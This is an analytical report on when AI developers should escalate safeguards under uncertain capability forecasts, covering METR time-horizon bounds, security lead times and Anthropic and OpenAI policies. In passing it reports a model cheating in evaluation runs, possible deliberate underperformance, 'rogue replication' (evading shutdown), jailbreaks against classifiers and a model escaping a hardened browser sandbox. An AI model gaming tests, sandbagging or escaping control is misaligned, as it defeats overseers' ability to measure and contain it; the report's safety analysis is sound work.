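Adding classifiers later also can't retrieve harmful instructions that users have already saved. In Anthropic's 2025 test, jailbreak attempts succeeded about 20 times as often without the classifiers as with them. Most unprotected months would probably pass without a serious attack, so the cost of one is an average over many harmless months and a very few terrible ones. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of an attack that did $1 trillion of damage, each month would cost $1 billion on average. Both numbers are invented, and the probability is especially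 hard to estimate.

### Security takes longer than a model generation

Classifiers take weeks or months to improve, but protection against a determined state takes years to build. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels. Level 2 should stop opportunistic professionals but not organised cybercriminals or insiders. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic recommends that the industry have roughly level 4 security once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research.

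RAND warned in the same report that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need investment "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to spend. In a later proposal that draws on that work, IFP judged the US still "years away" from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. It proposed a two-to-three-year programme, with tens of billions of dollars for full-scale secure data centres. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first published in March, sets a target of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead.

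These are targets rather than records of completed projects, so the lead time could well be longer. AI may shorten part of it, since OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, but they will help less with constructing a building. New models arrive much faster than this. OpenAI was already holding back GPT-6.1 Astra four weeks after confirming the first Astra's critical abilities.

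In the running example, horizons double every four months, so they would grow 64-fold over a two-year security project. The central estimate of the horizon at completion therefore reached the 64-hour threshold eight months ago, when the best model had a horizon of 1 hour, compared with 4 hours today. For a three-year project, it reached the threshold 20 months ago, when the best model's horizon was 7.5 minutes. With projects this slow, a developer would start immediately under either the central rule or the upper-bound rule, and the rules differ only on how overdue the project is.

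Starting need not cost tens of billions. IFP suggests developing the tools without necessarily deploying them all, and building small pilot facilities before any full-scale data centre.

### The ratio depends on the response

Constitutional classifiers already use a lower threshold for checking an exchange again than for refusing it. The first-stage probe sends about one exchange in 18 for a second check, while the whole system refuses about one in 2,000. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one uses only a little computing time.

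The same is true of escalation. All the sums in the next table are invented. The cost of a late alarm is the harm that this particular step would have prevented if the developer had taken it in time. The percentile follows from the cost ratio as before, and the last column uses the running example's 16% chance of crossing the threshold within a year.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a late alarm | Cost ratio | Percentile to act on | Act today? |
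|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests and report to the board | $0.5 million | $50 million | 100 | 99th | Yes |
| Switch on classifiers six months early | $40 million | $1 billion | 25 | 96th | Yes |
| Delay a release by a month | $300 million | $1.5 billion | 5 | 83rd | No, but only just |
| Halt training for three months | $3 billion | $6 billion | 2 | 67th | No |

A repeat test prevents no harm by itself, so running it late has a cost only because an earlier test might have brought other steps forward. For the classifiers, a false alarm costs $6 million in computation and $34 million in lost business, while a late alarm means one month without protection, at the $1 billion above.

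Most of that $1 billion would fall on people outside the company. IFP points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromised system could do. If the developer counted just 5% of it, the late alarm would cost $50 million, the ratio would fall from 25 to 1.25, and the right percentile would drop from the 96th to the 56th. A company that counts only its own losses can therefore end up close to the central estimate even if its arithmetic is correct.

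The figures for a halt depend heavily on what competitors do. If they continue, an unnecessary halt might cost $6 billion, and a timely one might prevent only $3 billion of harm because a competitor's model would cause the rest. That gives a ratio of 0.5 and puts the percentile at the 33rd. If the other leading developers stopped too, an unnecessary halt might cost only $1 billion. The ratio would then be 6 and the percentile the 86th, and halting would be slightly better than waiting even today. Repeating a set of tests makes sense in either case.

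A halt also needs almost no lead time. Security work may take years, so a company has to start it based on a projection of what its models will be able to do by the time the work is finished. But it can stop a training run within a day, so it has little reason to halt now because of what a model might be able to do next year, as long as it would actually stop when the time came.

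## How is the upper bound calculated, and has it held?

A company that starts its security work early has to trust somebody's calculation of the upper bound. METR published one in November 2025, in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with enough detail for outsiders to follow the steps and compare the result with later models. OpenAI's models have stayed below the bound in the figures published so far, though this was an easy test to pass. Two forecasts made by others in 2026 turned out, or now look, much too low.

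### How METR calculated it

To assess whether OpenAI could develop dangerous models within about six months of the report, METR resampled its results on 170 tasks using a method called a hierarchical bootstrap. As METR explains in a March 2026 note on its statistics, the method randomly draws families of similar tasks, then tasks from each family, then attempts at each task. Each draw repeats some tasks and omits others, so it represents a slightly different test that METR might have used.

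Each draw gave METR both a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the previous few years. A set of tasks that happens to suit recent models will raise the current horizon and also make growth look faster, so drawing the two numbers separately would miss some of the worst cases, in which both are high.

METR then moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally two months before it released this one. Its unreleased models would then be two months further along the trend than its public ones. METR chose this figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. The shift raises every projected horizon by about 24% at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, and by about 41% at a doubling time of four months.

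Finally, METR extended the trend from each draw and took the 97.5th percentile of the results at each future date. For April 2026, that percentile was 13 hours 25 minutes, compared with a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November.

### Where the width comes from

A rough calculation from published figures comes close to METR's upper bound. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the top of the interval was 2.16 times the estimate. Extending the estimate along a trend for about 200 days, from the shifted starting point in late September 2025 to early April 2026, gives a central projection. Multiplying that projection by 2.16 gives an approximate upper bound.

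The result depends on which trend one extends. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a revised set of tasks in January, lists several.

| Trend | Doubling time | Central estimate for April 2026 | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 5.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 6.2 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 17 hours |
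| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 9.6 hours | 21 hours |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 13 hours | 28 hours |

The 165-day trend gives almost exactly METR's figure. The match is partly luck, because these trends cover all developers, while METR fitted its trend only to OpenAI's models.

Most of the band's width comes from uncertainty about how capable the model already was. The top of the confidence interval for that starting capability is 4.7 times the bottom. METR's interval for the long-run doubling time runs from 162 to 223 days, and projections from those two ends differ by only about a quarter after 200 days and by a factor of about 2.3 after two years. For a projection of a few months, a developer that wants a narrower band should therefore improve its tests of the model it has.

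The choice of trend matters more than the uncertainty within any one trend, and resampling doesn't capture that choice. Someone who thought progress had sped up for good in 2024 would have put the upper bound above 20 hours using the data METR already had.

### Why METR judged 20 hours to be safe

METR used a ceiling of 20 hours instead of 13 hours 25 minutes to allow for other ways of calculating it. It then asked whether a model at that ceiling could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or carry out "rogue replication", METR's term for acquiring resources and evading shutdown without human help.

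A model with a 20-hour horizon still fails about half the time on tasks that take an expert 20 hours, such as rebuilding the workings of a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the horizon for 80% success to be about four times shorter, or about five hours, so the model would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach with so many failures. METR reasoned that, in at least some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. If people still have to do that review, they can't work ten times faster in those areas, even if the AI generates code instantly.

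METR also thought that its tests overstated the models' abilities. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems in the tests and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools, although the models of the time had time horizons of about an hour. An AI trying to replicate itself would need to be much more reliable, because police and fraud investigators would be working against it.

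These arguments are sensible, but they rest on how 2025 models behaved, and the 20-hour ceiling has no uncertainty band of its own. A developer can therefore calculate the upper bound carefully and still compare it with the wrong threshold. If the dangerous level had really been 12 hours, the 97.5th percentile would already have exceeded it.

### What METR assumed away

METR's percentile applies only if no algorithmic breakthrough or unusual increase in computing power breaks the trend. METR hoped to work with developers to judge how likely such breaks were and to catch them early.

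An upper bound that leaves out trend breaks is more likely to be exceeded than its stated percentile implies. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a trend break within the period, and that any break would take the model past the bound. The total chance of exceeding the bound is then 5% plus 2.5% of the remaining 95%, or about 7.4%, so the "97.5th percentile" is actually about the 93rd. A developer that acts on it behaves as if a late alarm were about 13 times as bad as a false one, when it may have meant to use a ratio of 39. The 5% is invented, but anyone who uses the bound has to assume some chance of a trend break, and leaving breaks out assumes that chance is zero.

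METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that METR had every tool known to drastically improve the model's performance. OpenAI also shared confidential information related to the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling, and METR concluded that the ceiling was justified. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. METR had been making such projections for only about eight months and warned that the trend might prove less informative than it hoped.

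### Did OpenAI's models stay below the bound?

GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its chart on 20 February 2026, had a time horizon of about 6.5 hours, less than half the upper bound for April. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' results by up to 20%. If the 6.5-hour figure doesn't include that correction, the true figure could be as low as just over 5 hours.

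The comparison stops short of April 2026, the date that matters. METR added GPT-5.4 in April, but its text gives no figure for that model, and in May it listed GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. The bound also covers models that OpenAI had not released, so a strict test would use the best model OpenAI had internally in April 2026. On METR's 60-day assumption, that model would have reached the public in about June.

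The central estimate looks less reliable. It was 5.5 to 6.2 hours for April in the first two rows of the table, and GPT-5.3-Codex was already above that in February. The change of tasks may explain this, because GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% longer on the revised set, at 3 hours 34 minutes instead of 2 hours 18 minutes. If METR had measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the revised tasks and found a similar increase, the central estimate would have been about 9 hours and the upper bound about 21, both well above GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon.

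METR might also have struggled to detect a time horizon above the upper bound. To find the limits of its original tasks, it calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This was about 10 hours on the full set, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven tasks it considered faulty. The bound of 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore close to the longest horizon the test could measure. The January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR still treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

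### Another developer's model

In March 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This already exceeded the upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected for OpenAI in April. METR had made no projection for Anthropic, so the result doesn't count as a miss, but the bound would have been too low as a limit for the whole industry.

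A bound for Anthropic would have been different. METR's revised figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. Applying the same 60-day shift and 131-day doubling time gives a central estimate of about 13 hours for mid-March and an upper bound of about 30 hours. Mythos Preview was above the central estimate and may well have been below the upper bound, but nobody can be sure because its figure of "at least 16 hours" has no upper limit.

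If Anthropic had set a threshold at 16 hours and made this calculation in November, an upper-bound rule would have required it to escalate. A central-estimate rule would have allowed it to wait, and a model would have reached the threshold by March. This is a single case, reconstructed afterwards with a revised set of tasks, but upper-bound rules are meant for cases like it.

It also shows a gap in projections based on one company's history. Once one developer has trained a model at a given level, others know it is possible and may learn how. A projection from OpenAI's past growth rate doesn't account for what OpenAI might learn from a competitor next month.

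### Two forecasts that were too low

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated how much AI progress would speed up by November. Its most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up. The group later inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

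On that reading, the outcome was above the 96th percentile of the group's boldest forecast. A developer that acted on the 95th percentile would have treated the speed-up as too unlikely to prepare for, and been wrong within three months. Because so little time had passed, the forecasters had probably misjudged how fast progress already was in August. As in METR's projection, uncertainty about the present may have mattered more than uncertainty about growth.

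The outcome is also an estimate, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, so 1.7 is a plausible estimate. If the true total speed-up was 1.3, the August forecast held. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

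Cotra forecast time horizons directly. The median forecast for the end of 2026 rose from 24 hours in January to over 100 hours seven weeks later. If the January range followed a bell curve in doublings of the time horizon, it implied only about a 1% chance of a 100-hour horizon. A revision that large should have been at least as unlikely, because new evidence usually settles only part of a question, and so a forecaster's best guess should move less, on average, than its distance from the final answer. The January range was probably too narrow, though Cotra may instead have seen something very surprising in those seven weeks.

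Cotra's second guess could still prove wrong. It may also be impossible to check, because 100 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure and, as Kinniment and colleagues warned, models are getting harder to measure.

Forecasts have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. The expected causes of faster progress had largely occurred, including much more reinforcement learning and several training runs larger than GPT-4's, but they had not produced a very large jump. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. A developer that had escalated on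 the 8-hour scenario would have had a false alarm in August, although Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours only about six months later.

### Errors that the bands leave out

All of these projections start from measured time horizons, and METR's intervals account for only some sources of measurement error. The next table lists the main sources and how much each affects a 50% time horizon.

| Source of error | Effect on the measured horizon | In METR's interval? | Estimate from |
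|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes | METR |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No | METR |
| Random error in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, with a possible range of 0 to 60% | No | METR |
| Ignoring people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher once included | No | ErnestScribbler |

The choice of tasks is the largest of these and the one that METR handles best. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors stressed that readers should take the published intervals literally. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, and the author said they had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

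The revised tasks provided a partial check on the intervals. For six of the seven models that METR lists with figures from both task sets, the new estimate fell inside the old 95% interval. The seventh estimate, for a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, fell by 57% to 3.6 minutes, just below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. Because the two sets overlap heavily, the new estimates should have stayed closer to the old ones than the intervals allowed. One miss in seven is therefore more notable than it would be for unrelated sets, where it would be unremarkable.

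The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Over a 12-month lead time, the 131-day trend gives a horizon about 1.5 times as long as the 165-day trend does.

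#### The shape of the curve

Near the limits of METR's test, a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve that METR fits to the results slope more gently, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct the slope.

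Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data with a more flexible curve, which moved the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's 95% intervals. Estimates for the strongest models hardly moved, which is mildly reassuring about current readings. The shorter horizons changed because tasks get barely harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement can carry a model across that whole range. This is a concern for projections, because nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again beyond a day. If it does, horizons could jump from 30 hours to several times that without any breakthrough, and a method that assumes a straight line would not predict the jump.

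The shape of growth over time is another open question. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that they matched the past equally well. The 95% range for when horizons would reach 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 with steady exponential growth, but started in July 2028 with a curve that bends upwards. The difference probably matters little for a six-month projection, but a developer planning a two- or three-year security project has to pick a curve or allow for several.

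A single assumption of this kind can matter more than everything else in a forecast. METR pointed out in its January note that the AI Futures Project's model is very sensitive to how quickly successive doublings get easier. Changing that setting can move the projected arrival of the first fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050.

#### The human times

Human completion times are least certain for the long tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities. METR had actual completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

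METR judged in its March note that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. With errors this large, many of the tasks METR lists as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length. These overestimates exaggerate the time horizons of the strongest models.

Failed attempts have the opposite effect. METR averages only successful times, so if several people fail a task and one fast expert finishes it in three hours, METR records it as a three-hour task. According to the January note, METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Counting them would increase the estimated task lengths and therefore the models' horizons.

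The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. If horizons double every four months, a 30% reduction would delay the date a model crosses a threshold by about two months, and a 47% increase would bring it forward by slightly more. In the running example, acting on the 90th percentile gives about five months of extra warning, and one unmodelled error of this size could remove more than two of them.

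The growth rate is more robust than the horizons, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The one exception, which nobody outside METR can test, is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth rate could differ from the published one.

#### Scoring and mistakes

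Decisions about individual runs can matter as much as the statistics. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated in 14 of 385 runs and counted those runs as failures. This lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper bound from 10 hours to 6. METR got an estimate of 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours, when it counted the cheating as success and also dropped the seven faulty tasks. Extending that bound along the 165-day trend gives about 40 hours for April 2026, twice METR's ceiling.

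METR had good reasons for its choice. The cheating was unambiguous, and looking for faulty tasks only among a model's failures is bound to raise its score. But the difference between 13 and 40 hours comes from scoring rules, and the published band doesn't include any of it.

Ordinary mistakes can also move an estimate across a threshold. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, and the March correction lowered that to about 12. A company with a 13-hour threshold would have raised an alarm in February and had reason to cancel it two weeks later, although the model had not changed.

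### How much can a few cases show?

A forecaster is well calibrated if outcomes exceed each stated percentile about as often as it implies, such as 10% of the time for the 90th percentile. A single result is very weak evidence about calibration, and it is weaker if the result stays within the upper bound than if it exceeds it.

Suppose someone thinks METR's "97.5th percentile" is equally likely to be accurate or to actually be an 85th percentile. Averaging the two possibilities gives an 8.8% chance that the true value exceeds the bound. Seeing the bound hold once lowers that chance only to 8.3%, because even a poor bound usually holds, while seeing it fail once raises the chance to 13%. The apparent success of METR's projection for OpenAI should therefore change people's estimates very little, and the misses deserve more weight.

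These two misses deserve less weight than the same calculation suggests, though. The AI Futures Project and Cotra used different methods from METR's and forecast different things, so their errors are only indirect evidence about METR's bound. People are also more likely to write about a forecast that went badly wrong than one that turned out fine. And both misses date from 2026, when progress seems to have sped up. If both forecasts missed the same acceleration, they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

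To show with 95% confidence that the truth exceeds a bound no more than 2.5% of the time, a forecaster would need about 119 independent projections without a failure, which would take about 60 years at two a year. Making projections for many developers at once would help less than it seems to, because METR gives every model much the same tasks, and a flaw in those tasks could push all the projections off in the same direction.

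Lower percentiles are much easier to check. In ten independent forecasts, the actual result would exceed an accurate 80th percentile five or more times only about 3% of the time. If the supposed 80th percentile were really the median, this would happen 62% of the time. Five years of half-yearly projections could expose a badly overconfident forecaster if the forecaster had published the 80th percentile along with the higher one and the tests could still measure the models.

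## Which estimate do company policies and EU rules act on?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not tied escalation to a percentile in their safety policies, and neither has the EU in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, although outsiders could check a published 80th percentile within a few years. The companies use phrases such as "appears likely to cross" and "cannot rule out", which imply very different levels of caution.

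### Four kinds of trigger

A company can escalate when it has proof that a model has crossed the threshold, when it judges a crossing more likely than not, when it can no longer rule one out, or when the model reaches a line set below the threshold. If "proof" and "ruling out" both mean 95% confidence, the cost-loss rule gives the cost ratio that each choice implies.

| What triggers escalation | Percentile that has to reach the threshold | Implied cost ratio | Example |
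|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a crossing | 5th | about 0.05 | OpenAI's test of whether AI research has sped up fivefold for several months |
| Best estimate | 50th | 1 | OpenAI's conclusion in September 2026 that its Astra model was at the Critical level |
| Failure to rule out a crossing | 95th | 19 | Anthropic's 2025 policy |
| Margin below the threshold | Depends on the margin | Depends on the margin | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds |

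A company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous is acting on the lower edge of the band, as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a late alarm. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio for biological weapons, but people implicitly apply it when they give "there is no evidence that the model is dangerous" as a reason to wait.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses three triggers. OpenAI tests any model with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold. If a model "appears likely to cross" one, the company starts work on safeguards. Once OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, decides that the model has crossed the threshold, the company requires those safeguards for release.

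Building safeguards is the step with the longest lead time, but OpenAI's commitment to start it applies only at about the central estimate, because "likely" usually means more than 50%. OpenAI is free to start sooner.

The framework is more cautious about test scores. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to get results from the model. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's options include using "a conservative upper bound" of its results. A score just under the threshold should therefore be treated as probably crossing it, though OpenAI gives no figure for how much to adjust scores upward.

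### Caution about today's model is not a projection

A company that escalates because it cannot rule out that its model crosses a capability threshold is acting on an upper bound, but usually one on what the model can do now. This can give less warning than the central estimate from a projection of its future capabilities.

In the running example, the threshold is 64 hours and safeguards take 12 months. The top of METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2.16 times the estimate. With the same relative error, evaluators could rule out a 64-hour horizon until the measured horizon reached about 30 hours. On the central path, the model would cross the threshold little more than four months later, so a developer that started work on safeguards only at that point would finish more than seven months late. A developer that used only the central estimate, but projected it 12 months ahead,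 would start when the horizon was 8 hours.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider, with an upper bound 5.5 times the estimate. With that much error, the developer would escalate almost ten months before the crossing. Noisier tests give more warning, but the amount of warning doesn't depend on how long the safeguards take to build. The approach works best for safeguards that are nearly finished, such as classifiers that a company only has to switch on.

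### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had safeguards in that state when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguards, which made up its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, included constitutional classifiers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic required them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

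Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was "sufficiently below" the threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic recognised that it might treat models this way for a long time when they were "not demonstrably close" to the threshold.

In the main trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, and users of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Users of Opus 4 scored 63%, a 2.53-fold uplift over the internet group. Anthropic judged that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk and that anything up to 2.8-fold was acceptable.

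The central estimate for Opus 4 was therefore about half the level of concern and within the acceptable range. Anthropic still found it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". A rough calculation supports this. Anthropic reported the 25% and the 63% each with a margin of 13 points. If that is the standard deviation among nine participants per group, the 95% range for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6, with the upper end above the 2.8-fold line but below the fivefold one.

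This trial could not have provided proof. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect scores for everyone who used Opus 4 would have been only a fourfold uplift.

The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 ability, and 72% on another. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the threshold of 27 and the previous model's 18. In the planning trial, every participant made critical errors, whether or not they used Claude.

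Anthropic also used judgement when ruling out the need for ASL-3. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, in a middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic weighed these scores against the other results, including an uplift of only 1.7-fold, and decided that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3.

When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them and might remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. It presented the step as a choice to "err on the side of caution", but its policy required the safeguards if it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

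A forecast had played a part earlier. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but Anthropic began to implement the standard anyway, "in anticipation of near future model releases" (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It started the slow work because of the forecast, and then had to have the safeguards in use once it could not rule out that a model had crossed the capability threshold. Only the second step was a firm rule, though a company whose safeguards take a long time to prepare needs both.

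### OpenAI's precautionary "High" designations

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it did not have "definitive evidence" of this ability and called the designation precautionary. It used almost the same words for GPT-5 in August.

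OpenAI's wording indicates that it had no proof of a crossing, but the company could have used the same wording whether it thought the chance of one was 60% or 2%. Anthropic at least published the uplift it had measured and the levels it used for comparison.

An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards, while conceding that nobody could be sure it was dangerous. This argument depends on how the burden of the safeguards compares with the harm they might prevent. They included refusing suspicious requests and sending some for expert review, which is a small burden if the alternative might be a pandemic.

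### Did later tests justify the alarms?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the models of that period. From June to August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The tasks together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the people had only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

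Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

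Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is below Anthropic's 2.8-fold line. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic's compares marks for a written plan and Hong's compares success in the laboratory, but the laboratory trial is closer to the danger that the threshold describes.

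An earlier laboratory pilot also found no uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people tried basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. Their success also suggested that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe.

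The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices modest help, and a company acting on its central estimate would have been right to leave the safeguards off. But the alarms could still have been justified. If a late alarm is 25 times as bad as a false one (the invented ratio used earlier for classifiers), a company should act on a 4% chance that the alarm is warranted.

Later models did cross the companies' thresholds. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in biology, "met our threshold for High capability", and Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The 2025 warnings look early rather than false, but neither company had said how soon it expected a model to cross, so nobody can properly judge how accurate the warnings were.

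### Twenty-five days of warning

OpenAI's next major alarm was about cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. The company had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

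Further tests led OpenAI to conclude on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks. It might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

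Acting on the upper bound therefore gave OpenAI 25 more days than waiting for its best estimate. The extra time helped with safeguards that take weeks, such as better monitoring, but made little difference to security projects that take years.

In its framework, OpenAI promised extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but did not specify how far ahead to forecast or how likely a model had to be to reach that level. It also committed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI still wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. A rule that set a date and a probability might have forced OpenAI to start updating it earlier.

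### Margins below the threshold

Anthropic once had a numerical margin. Its 2023 policy called for tests that would give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about six months.

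Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because, as it explained in the policy's changelog, it found that the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also admitted in a log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It replaced the buffer by asking staff to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next full round of tests.

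Under the new rules, a full round was due when effective compute had grown fourfold or after six months of other improvements. At 35-fold a year, fourfold growth takes almost five months, so a model that finished one round just below the threshold could spend most of that time above it. Anthropic partly allowed for this by letting the executive in charge of the policy limit further training of a model "just barely below" the threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Staff also had to include some margin for what outsiders might do with a stolen or modified copy.

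Anthropic was right that nobody could justify a buffer of exactly six. But if a company doesn't know how large a buffer it needs, the cost-loss rule favours a larger one, as long as late alarms are much worse than false ones. The requirement that models be "sufficiently" far below the threshold kept a margin in principle, but it gave no number, so outsiders could not tell when Anthropic had used up the margin. Anthropic acknowledged that quantitative predictions "may become necessary".

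By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. That month it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it publishes reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models.

#### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

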